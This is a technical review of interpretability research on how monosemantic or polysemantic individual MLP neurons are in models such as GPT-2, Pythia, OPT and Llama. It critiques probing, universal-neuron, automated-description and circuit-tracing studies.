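A high average could also come from a neuron that responds only to French nouns, so the researchers looked at the candidate neuron's activation on every token. It was active on French text and almost nowhere else. They also compared its activation on the same token in different languages, to check that it was responding to the context and not just to typically French tokens. The same comparison works for code. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" only when the code is written in Go, although many programming languages use that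 word.

In the last test, ablation, Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero on all text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this increased the loss on French passages by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. Larger models probably have other neurons that carry much of the same information.

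These tests make a good case that the neuron's main role is to detect French, but they could easily miss a rare second role. Suppose the neuron also helps to predict a token that occurs once in 100,000 tokens of English. Even if removing the neuron increased the loss on that token by 5, the average loss on English would rise by only 0.00005. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless think that their context neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, so even its main feature is not exactly "French text".

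Most of the context neurons were in middle layers. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though not for every feature. A lower score for single neurons doesn't necessarily mean more polysemanticity. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online posts written in capitals. Each of these three neurons would be more specific than the small model's neuron, but even the best of them would be worse at detecting capitals in general.

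### Newer models with many experts

Researchers have recently used the same kind of probe on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many separate ones, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts are much less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLP layers. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026), probes for features related to personalisation worked better on mixture-of-experts models than on models with ordinary MLP layers, and the gap was still wide when the probe could use only one neuron. The paper presents this as confirmation that the experts' neurons are monosemantic.

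That conclusion is too strong, since a neuron can be an excellent detector of one feature and also respond to others. The comparison may also favour the mixture-of-experts models, because it matched models by the number of parameters they use for each token. The mixture-of-experts models therefore have more neurons in total, which gives a search more candidates. And if the router sends mostly French text to one expert, even a neuron that fires on nearly everything the expert receives will look like a French detector.

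But the router could also actually make neurons cleaner, as *The Expert Strikes Back* proposes, because a neuron can't respond to text that never reaches it. Testing this would require rating randomly chosen neurons from both kinds of model over their whole activation range.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Another way to search is to train the same model several times from different random starting points and look for neurons that appear every time. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this with five versions of GPT-2 medium in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They expected that recurring neurons were more likely to be monosemantic, and hoped that counting them might approximate the number of independently meaningful neurons.

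For each neuron $i$ in the first copy, they computed its correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ with every neuron $j$ in another copy over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. They then repeated this after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of them, which gives a baseline correlation $\bar\rho_{i,j}$. The excess correlation is the average difference over the four other copies:

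$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{4} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)} \right).$$

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues say that universal neurons usually have clear interpretations, but don't report how many do. They used several hundred automated tests to sort these neurons into families. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or part of a word, and appear mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found a universal neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Other families respond to the previous token, to grammar or to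 a topic, such as places in Japan. In later layers, almost all universal neurons make some group of tokens more or less likely to come next. One affects the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

Universal neurons also have an unusual distribution of inputs to the nonlinearity. These inputs are usually negative but occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that activates only for a specific feature. The inputs of other neurons roughly follow a bell curve.

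### Why 1 to 5% is not the share of monosemantic neurons

A universal neuron can be polysemantic. Suppose two neurons in different copies both fire at 1 on the word "apple", and each also fires at 0.5 on an unrelated word that the other ignores. If all three words are equally rare, the correlation between the neurons is

$$\frac{1 \times 1}{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.8.$$

If the baseline were below 0.3 and the other copies had similar matches, both neurons would count as universal. Something like this may happen in real models. Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons within one model that looked like duplicates but had different weights. One of their explanations is that these neurons respond to the same common feature but to different sets of rarer ones.

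A monosemantic neuron can also fail the test. If one copy has a single neuron for Canada and the others each have five neurons, one for each of five equally common parts of Canada, the Canada neuron's correlation with each of the five is only $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, so it is not universal. A monosemantic neuron might also fail because, in the other copies, its feature shares a neuron with unrelated features.

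The percentage also depends heavily on the cut-off, which Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the search on five copies of GPT-2 small, using only 5 million tokens. Three-quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6.

Nandan and colleagues also found that universal neurons are stable: more than 80% of those at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect coming from those in the first layer. Setting all the other neurons to zero made little difference. Taken literally, this means that the model can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons without much harm, which is surprising enough to need an independent check. If it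 is true, we can learn little about the neurons that most affect the model's predictions from a count that weights every neuron equally.

### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons never fire on any text researchers try. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is exactly zero when it doesn't fire. On more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, court documents and computer code, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never fired. All of these "dead" neurons were in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, perhaps because it applies LayerNorm at a different point from the others.

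Whether we count dead neurons can change which layer appears to have the largest share of monosemantic neurons. Suppose an early layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 700 are dead, 60 respond to one feature and 240 respond to several. Monosemantic neurons make up 6% of all neurons in that layer but 20% of the live ones. Suppose a later layer has 1,000 neurons, all live, of which 100 (10%) are monosemantic. The later layer has the larger share if we count all neurons, but the early layer does if we count only live ones.

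Someone studying what the active parts of a layer do can leave out the dead neurons, but someone studying how a model uses its capacity should include them. Counting dead neurons as polysemantic because a rater can't find a rule for them would be a mistake. In the early layer, it would raise the polysemantic share from 24% to 94%.

Voita and colleagues point out that some of these "dead" neurons could respond to patterns that were missing from their text. A neuron that fires on average once in 5 million tokens, for example, has only about a 2% chance of not firing in 20 million tokens, but an 82% chance of not firing in 1 million. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it doesn't fire during one training step of about 1 million tokens. By that definition, more than 30% of neurons were dead in models trained with the recommended penalty on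 activations, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the one for OPT.

Most newer models don't have such a clear boundary. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), they mainly use gated layers with smooth functions, which produce many values near zero instead of exact zeros. Researchers then have to decide how small an activation must be for a neuron to count as silent, and the number of dead neurons depends on that choice.

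### Neurons for single words and for positions

Voita and colleagues searched the live neurons in OPT for detectors of single words. A neuron qualified if a group of at most five tokens caused at least 95% of its firings, and if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The tokens were mostly variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. This rule counts every activation above zero, not just the top examples, so it is a demanding test of monosemanticity.

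The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of the total across its 64 layers of 36,864 neurons each. Together they detected more than 10,000 tokens, and different layers mostly detected different tokens. More than 80% of these neurons also wrote to the residual stream in a direction that made the tokens they detected less likely to be predicted next.

Other neurons depended mainly on a token's position in the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each fired only in certain ranges of positions, and together they covered every position. The text that activated such a neuron most strongly could be about anything, so a rater looking for a shared topic might call the neuron polysemantic. In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a different kind of neuron that is also easy to misjudge. It makes the model's predictions less certain but hardly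 affects which next tokens the model ranks highest, so a search based on a list of words and topics would not have found it.

The 0.2% is therefore a lower bound for one narrow kind of clean neuron, not an estimate of how many neurons are clean. Sparse probing results have the same limitation. If 100 features each had their own monosemantic neuron, those neurons would make up 0.8% of the smallest Pythia model and 0.02% of the largest, and a longer list of features could raise both figures. These searches prove that some neurons are at least very nearly monosemantic. Those for single words are mostly in early layers, and those for languages and other contexts are mostly in middle layers. To estimate a rate for a whole layer, researchers have to choose neurons at random and then find out what each one responds to.

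## Automatic descriptions of neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

Most of the figures so far come from models with ungated MLP layers, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Llama, Gemma and Qwen use gated layers, and researchers have studied their neurons mainly by having other language models describe them. One project described every MLP neuron in a Llama model. Two smaller projects tried to capture the different things a single neuron responds to, and their results depend heavily on how they produced and grouped the descriptions.

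### Two descriptions for every neuron

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. Because a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, treated the two signs as separate units, which makes about 917,500 units. For each neuron, they collected the excerpts with the most positive activations and those with the most negative, and described each set separately.

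One example is a neuron whose most negative activations fall on text about Portland, Puget Sound and houses for sale in Washington state. Its most positive activations fall on text that mentions East Coast beers, a timestamp from the US Eastern time zone and the Eastern Sierra. The Eastern Sierra is in California, so "east" may describe the positive side better than "East Coast". Each sign looks monosemantic on its own, but together they could count as two features or as one feature with two opposite values.

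Gating is one reason to expect such pairs. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a strong activation of either sign usually needs a large positive gate value, and the other factor determines the sign. In the example, the gate value might be large for American regions, while the sign of the other factor distinguishes east from west. Choi and colleagues report that a neuron's positive and negative activations are often related, but they don't give a figure.

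Any count of polysemantic neurons depends on whether a neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as one unit or two. If every neuron responded to one feature when positive and to an unrelated one when negative, the polysemantic share would be 100% if each neuron were counted as one unit and 0% if each sign were counted separately.

### Choosing the best of 25 descriptions

Choi and colleagues took their excerpts from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. For each sign of each neuron's activation, an explainer model read 10 to 20 top examples, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and wrote a short description. It did this 25 times with different examples. A second model, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activations from each description. The description with the highest explanation score, which is the correlation between predicted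 and real activations, went into the database.

The explainer was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that Choi and colleagues trained on the original model's best descriptions. To produce this training data, the original model wrote 50 descriptions each for the positive and negative activations of every neuron in a random sample of 2,000. The database cost about $21,000 to make, or less than five cents per neuron.

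Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows why it is worth generating so many candidate descriptions. Its top examples include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Four of the five candidates that Choi and colleagues print for it scored 0.28 or less, including one about technical terms and one about the stability or quality of something. The fifth, which scored 0.86, is that the neuron responds to fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and to the Cyrillic letters for "nab".

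One rule about spelling predicts this neuron's strong activations well, but a rater looking for a shared topic would probably have called it polysemantic. An automatic method that made only one attempt at describing it could easily have given it a score near zero. The average best score kept rising with more attempts, though the gains shrank, so some neurons that still have low scores may also have better descriptions that haven't been found.

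The 25 attempts per sign required a simulator that took little compute to run. Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the activation on each token, as a whole number from 0 to 10, from a description and an excerpt. They warn that such a model can learn links between a description's wording and the neuron's activations that a human reader would not see. A description could then score well without helping a person understand the neuron.

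### What a mean score of 0.61 can bear

To compare the automatic descriptions with human ones, Choi and colleagues randomly picked 100 neurons and one activation sign (positive or negative) for each. Four people first tried the task on a few neurons, and the one with the best scores, a co-author of the study, described all 100. The annotator spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing the simulator's score. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55.

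With a different simulator, a larger Llama model that was given instructions but no special training, the same descriptions of the same neurons averaged 0.38 and 0.34. The ranking did not change, but the score fell by more than a third. In the idealised calculation for GPT-2 XL, a neuron with $K$ equally common triggers and a perfect description of one of them scores about $1/\sqrt{K}$. A score of 0.61 would therefore imply 2.7 triggers, and a score of 0.38 almost seven. Changing only the simulator more than doubles the estimate, so neither figure is a usable count.

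For the same reason, we can't conclude that Llama's neurons are less polysemantic than those of GPT-2 XL, whose explanations had an average score of 0.15. Choi and colleagues scored positive and negative activations separately, kept the best of 25 descriptions and used a trained simulator. They also scored descriptions on 20 top examples and 5 random excerpts, whereas OpenAI's top-and-random scoring used five of each. The two studies also used different texts. Any of these differences could raise the score, and several would raise it even for a polysemantic neuron.

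The mix of 20 and 5 is especially lenient on a neuron whose second feature activates it more weakly, because that feature may never appear in the scored text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover a neuron's weaker activations, and they sometimes found that a behaviour of the model depended on those activations. They also mention "bible" neurons that were active on examples unrelated to the Bible.

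In GPT-2 XL, the scores in most layers cluster near zero, while in Llama they cluster near or above 0.5. Llama's average score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises, whereas in GPT-2 XL later layers scored worse. In Llama's layers 14 to 18, 30 and 31, the scores form two separate groups. This could mean that some neurons in these layers follow a simple rule and others don't. But the histograms treat the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate units, so the low group might also consist of signs on which a neuron never fires strongly.

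Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, 2025) tested Transluce's descriptions without a simulator. They sampled 80 neurons from each of the 32 layers. For each description, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. About 90% of Transluce's descriptions passed, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Simpler descriptions, written from top examples in a single attempt, passed about 86% of the time.

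The descriptions therefore usually name something that activates the neuron. The test doesn't show whether anything else does, because the description "legal text" would pass even for a neuron that activates on both legal text and recipes. The test is also easy to pass, since the sentences only have to activate the neuron more than unrelated ones do.

In a second test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues forced a neuron to a high value and asked a language model whether the resulting text matched the neuron's description. Descriptions based on the tokens that a neuron promotes did better on this test than Transluce's. Considering both what activates a unit and what it promotes can also show that seemingly unrelated examples belong together. One unit in their study activates on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war, which suggests a single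 feature that covers phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

### Clusters of explanations in NeuronScope

Transluce gave each sign of a neuron's activation one description, which hides any second meaning. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, tried to separate and count the meanings. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, writes long explanations of a neuron's top examples, keeping every plausible cue. It then splits the explanations into single conditions of the form "this neuron activates when ...". Another model turns each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The number of groups is the neuron's number of meanings.

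| Model | Layers | Mean clusters per neuron, in layer order | Mean explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 5.05, 5.53, 4.70, 4.48 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.48, 2.49, 2.22, 2.32 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 2.29, 2.37, 2.26, 2.42 | 0.56–0.59 |

There are problems with both the choice of neurons and the clustering, but taken at face value, the results show that the average neuron in all three models is polysemantic and that Llama's neurons have about twice as many meanings as Gemma's and Qwen's. If each cluster were a separate feature, the counts could also be used to roughly estimate how many features a layer represents.

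Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, which in Llama is 1.4% of the layer. A neuron that fires on a large share of all text is likely to respond to something broad or to many things, so these 200 should have more meanings than average. A neuron that detects one rare word had almost no chance of being selected. The reported averages therefore don't represent the whole layer.

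The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of points and discards isolated points as noise. Liu and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to two sentences, so 16 sentences can form at most eight clusters and five can form at most two. The count therefore depends on how many sentences GPT-4o writes. If it wrote twice as many conditions for Llama's neurons as for Gemma's, perhaps because the top examples for Llama's neurons were harder to summarise, that alone could produce a gap of the observed size. The settings were the same for all three models, so they can't explain the gap by themselves, but they make it sensitive to differences in the explanations.

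The clustering method may also set a lower limit on the counts. By default, the standard HDBSCAN software never returns exactly one cluster. It either finds at least two or treats every point as noise. Liu and colleagues report only one setting, the minimum cluster size. If they kept the default, even a perfectly monosemantic neuron could not receive a count of 1, and the averages of 2.2 to 2.5 for Gemma and Qwen would be close to 2, the lowest count possible for a neuron with any clusters.

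The printed examples show what the clusters contain. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, GPT-4o's explanations became 16 conditions and then six meanings:

- the symbol # on its own, or code with empty or oddly placed double curly brackets
- a plus sign, particularly in lists of changes to code
- the symbol # at the start of a comment in Python
- faulty code
- unfinished code
- the start of a line that contains a comment in code

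The first, third and sixth overlap heavily, and all six concern programming. One mentions "oddly placed" brackets, which are probably the pipeline's own marks, since it puts double curly brackets around activating tokens before showing them to GPT-4o. In two of the original 16 conditions, the neuron fires on words like "calculate" and "compute". This is the best candidate for a second meaning, but it is missing from the final six. For this neuron, the method seems to have counted one feature several times and dropped another.

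Neuron 12085 in the same layer responds to the names of American towns. A single description in Transluce's style lists Corvallis, Rolla, Pullman, Stillwater and others, with a university or a state often appearing just before the name. NeuronScope gives three meanings instead: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. These three meanings are narrower and wider versions of one idea rather than unrelated features.

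The explanation scores can't show how many clusters are real. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o revise each description up to five times in response to its score, which raised the average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 but didn't change the number of clusters. If clusters overlap, their descriptions will still overlap after being improved. Liu and colleagues also suggest that neurons become more polysemantic in deeper layers, but their counts for Llama are lowest in the deepest layer they tested.

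### Five descriptions for every neuron in PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, cluster the texts that activate a neuron rather than sentences describing it. They select 1,000 excerpts of up to 512 tokens from the top 1% of a neuron's activations and sort them by similarity into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from its 20 strongest examples, with the activating tokens marked.

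The method gives every neuron five groups, regardless of how many meanings the neuron has, so it doesn't count meanings. Kopf and colleagues measure polysemanticity by how similar the five descriptions are. A neuron for units of time received nearly the same description for almost every group, which indicates monosemanticity. Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL was on OpenAI's "possibly monosemantic" list, but its descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

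That neuron may well be polysemantic, but its descriptions could also differ because some of them are wrong. Kopf and colleagues tested each description by having Gemini write ten texts to match it, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 unrelated texts. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a matching text activates the neuron more than an unrelated one. A useless description scores 0.5 on average. They tested 60 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and 60 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 20 from each of three layers in each model.

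| Descriptions tested | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five PRISM descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five PRISM descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One description from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The first row makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five guesses will score well by chance. When Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions from other neurons, the best of the five still averaged 0.65. The real descriptions clearly beat that in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the best real description averaged 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.78, so it is much less clear that real descriptions beat random ones there.

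The five descriptions of a Llama neuron were also about as different from each other as random descriptions would be. By Kopf and colleagues' measure, this makes Llama's neurons highly polysemantic. But the average description in Llama did hardly better than chance at predicting what activates the neuron. Wrong descriptions would differ from each other whether the neuron had one meaning or ten, so the low similarity is weak evidence that Llama's neurons are polysemantic.

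Kopf and colleagues' test may be part of the problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed the earlier method in the Llama column, and in their own test it came close to the 90% that Transluce's descriptions reached. They took a neuron's highest activation in each text, while Kopf and colleagues averaged over all tokens. If a neuron fires at 10 on one token in a text of 500, this adds only 0.02 to the average, and small fluctuations on the other 499 tokens can easily hide it. In a gated neuron, positive and negative activations also cancel in the average. PRISM ranks its excerpts by the same average, so it may miss the texts that contain a neuron's strongest single firings.

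Kopf and colleagues also compared different parts of the activation range in GPT-2 XL. The best description averaged 0.85 when the excerpts came from the top quarter of activations and 0.69 when they came from the bottom quarter, barely above the score for random descriptions. Weak activations may be noise, or Gemini may be unable to find the rule behind them. One of the researchers also labelled the groups for six units and rated how mixed each unit was, to check the automatic measure against human judgment. The ratings agreed well with the measure, but six units are too few to show that it works in general. The researchers found no consistent trend with depth among the models and layers they tested.

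### Activation ranges in the residual stream

Another way to look for several meanings in a unit is to compare its activations on different classes of labelled text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al.) does this for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, mainly in the second-to-last layer, so the results don't apply directly to MLP neurons.

In GPT-2, the top residual stream coordinates for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, over twice the overlap expected by chance. Much of this excess may arise because Haider and colleagues rank coordinates by their average absolute value on each class. A coordinate that averages 50.2 on positive reviews and 49.8 on negative ones ranks near the top for both, even if its value is near 50 on every text. Coordinates differ in their typical size, so a large overlap is likely even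 if none of them encodes whether a review is positive or negative.

Haider and colleagues' main claim is that different meanings occupy different parts of a unit's activation range. For a single class of text, almost every unit's activations follow a bell curve, and they report that the curves for different classes have different centres and limited overlap. If this were true of most units, polysemantic units would be easier to interpret than they seem, because the activation level would show which meaning applied.

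The paper's own measurements support this much better for some models than for others. On encyclopedia entries from 14 classes, the curves for two classes overlapped by less than 25% in 86% of comparisons in BERT, 67% in GPT-2 and 27% in Llama. On short texts labelled with an emotion, the overlap in Llama was less than 25% in only 4% of comparisons and more than 50% in 76% of them.

Training may explain much of this difference. The versions of BERT and GPT-2 had been fine-tuned to sort texts into these classes, while Llama had only a few examples in its prompt. Haider and colleagues also recorded GPT-2 and Llama at the point where the model is about to name the class. A coordinate that separates the classes there may reflect the model's upcoming answer rather than several properties of the text that share a unit. One would also expect a bell curve from any sum of many small contributions,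 such as a coordinate of the residual stream.

Haider and colleagues also tested the ranges by intervention. To erase a class, they set a coordinate to zero only when its activation fell within 2.5 standard deviations of that class's mean, and compared this with setting it to zero every time. In GPT-2, on the encyclopedia entries, zeroing every time lowered accuracy on the other classes by 15 percentage points, while the range method lowered it by 1.5. In Llama, the losses were 91 and 66 points. The range method did less damage in both models, but it also changes fewer activations, so some of that advantage would appear even if the ranges had no particular meaning. The 66-point loss means that most of what the other classes depend on in Llama lies inside the same ranges.

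## Small sets of neurons that control particular tasks

Researchers can also start from a model's behaviour and look for the neurons responsible. This is called circuit tracing, and a circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Most recent work builds circuits from dictionary features (the units of a sparse autoencoder) or similar learned units, because researchers generally believe neurons are too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. On a grammar task, they found circuits of about 200 neurons that worked as well as circuits of dictionary features.

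This is good evidence that neurons can be a useful unit for circuit tracing, but much weaker evidence about how many neurons are polysemantic, because one task may involve only a small part of what each neuron responds to.

### Ranking neurons by their effect on an answer

The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Some of the test sentences have a distracting second noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues measured agreement with $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

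A neuron matters for this preference if its activation changes when the subject changes from singular to plural, and if the preference depends on that activation. With $x$ for the original sentence, $x'$ for the version with the other number and $h_i$ for the neuron's activation, its contribution is roughly

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(h_i(x) - h_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\right],$$

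averaged over 300 pairs of sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference. The neuron then contributes 0.4. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice.

A derivative taken at one point can give a poor estimate of the neuron's effect if that effect levels off at higher activations. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results from relevance patching (RelP), which computes the derivative once in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats the attention pattern, the normalisation scale and the nonlinear part of each gate as constants. A gated neuron then becomes a product of two linear terms, $ab$. Multiplying each term by its derivative and adding the products counts the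 neuron's contribution twice ($ab + ab = 2ab$), so RelP halves the sum.

### Keeping the circuit or removing it

The highest-scoring neurons form the circuit $C$. Arora and colleagues tested it in the original model, on sentences they had not used for the ranking. They set some neurons to their average activation over a dataset and let the rest of the model run as usual. Let $m(C)$ be the average preference when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, $m(\overline{C})$ the preference when only the other neurons do, $m(M)$ the preference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every neuron is at its average. Then

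$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the full preference on its own, and a completeness of 0, because no preference remains without it. If the preference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron averaged, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

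In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, or about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of dictionary features, but RelP removed this difference.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on those coordinates, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. This adds to the evidence from compound words that the neuron axes are special.

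The model needs more than the 200 neurons to complete these sentences. The attention layers keep working, and a neuron set to its average still provides whatever all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also ran a version of the test that set neurons to zero and ranked them without using the paired sentences, and neurons still gave the smallest circuits.

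Dictionary features may still have an advantage in other settings. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits of neurons with circuits of dictionary features on six other tasks in Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary feature circuits had 226 units on average and the neuron circuits had 2,242, but removing either kind reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Some of this difference in size comes from the procedure. For each example, they kept the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but only the top 10% of the 10,700 to 31,100 dictionary features that received a score, so the neuron circuits started out roughly 8 to 22 times larger.

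### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to link Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. They kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens.

They chose 23 of these neurons by hand because their descriptions in Transluce's database were particularly meaningful. They sorted them into six groups: capital (six neurons), state (six), Dallas (two), Texas (two), saying a capital (four) and saying Austin (three). Some of the labels fit only loosely. One of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "saying Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

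To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the labels. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. They picked one multiplier for each group, so it would help to know how often they could change the answer with random groups of neurons by picking a multiplier for each.

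A test on a single neuron is more convincing because it covers 50 questions of this kind. The description of neuron 8079 in layer 23 refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

The 23 neurons are not representative of typical neurons, or even of the circuit. Each had to contribute strongly to this answer and have a description that made sense for it. The selection left out the other 234 neurons, or 91% of the circuit. Arora and colleagues had also removed 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many positions. The six groups match those from an earlier study of a different model, so the researchers knew what to look for.

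*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post that discusses this work, also points out that the account of the circuit is based on hand-picked neurons. To find out how many of the circuit's 257 neurons are monosemantic, someone would have to rate a random sample of them over their whole activation range, on text mostly unrelated to capitals.

### Why polysemantic neurons can form a clean circuit

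Suppose a neuron responds to five unrelated features: plural subjects, legal terms, recipes, Korean and HTTP requests. Ignoring the nonlinearity, its activation is

$$h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + a_4 f_4 + a_5 f_5,$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of each feature. In the agreement test, only the first feature differs between the two sentences of a pair, so

$$h(x) - h(x') = a_1\big(f_1(x) - f_1(x')\big).$$

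The other four features cancel, so the neuron behaves exactly like one that responds only to plural subjects. Keeping or removing the circuit doesn't reveal them either, because none of the test sentences contains recipes or Korean. A circuit of 200 such neurons could have perfect faithfulness and completeness.

A small circuit is better evidence about distributed representation than about polysemanticity, since it shows that the model needs only a few neurons to represent the relevant features. Those neurons can still be polysemantic, as in the earlier example of Python code and romance novels.

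Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found may be like this. They had the model solve 10,000 addition problems and searched for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the sum. Neuron 10677 in layer 21 contributes an average of 2.4% of the total score when the sum ends in 1, and almost nothing otherwise. But its description is about the word "and" before lists. The match with the last digit is unlikely to be a coincidence from searching many neurons, because a similar search based on the sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 found no good matches.

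However, an unrelated description doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes when the sum ends in 7, while its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents and history. Both could come from a single feature, numbers ending in 7, and the model that wrote the description may have focused on the wrong part of the examples.

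Neuron 725 in layer 19, part of a circuit for verb agreement, is harder to explain with one feature. The description of its positive activations concerns chemical production, while the description of its negative activations lists the French words "pourrait", "pourra", "va" and "a". All four are third-person singular verb forms, which fits a role in agreement. Someone who knew the neuron only from this task would have no reason to connect it with chemistry.

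### Circuits that differ between examples and tasks

Arora and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over many sentences built from the same template. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for every example, then defined a task's circuit as the neurons that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They used models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks such as addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions.

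Very few neurons recurred this often. In the median case, only about 4% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. When Li and Subramani used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the ranking method. Each example's neuron circuit was very large, at 10% of all neurons, so many of its neurons may have mattered little. But neurons recurred much less than heads and blocks at every circuit size the researchers tried. The ranking method also mattered, since only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either method's circuit for a task appeared in both.

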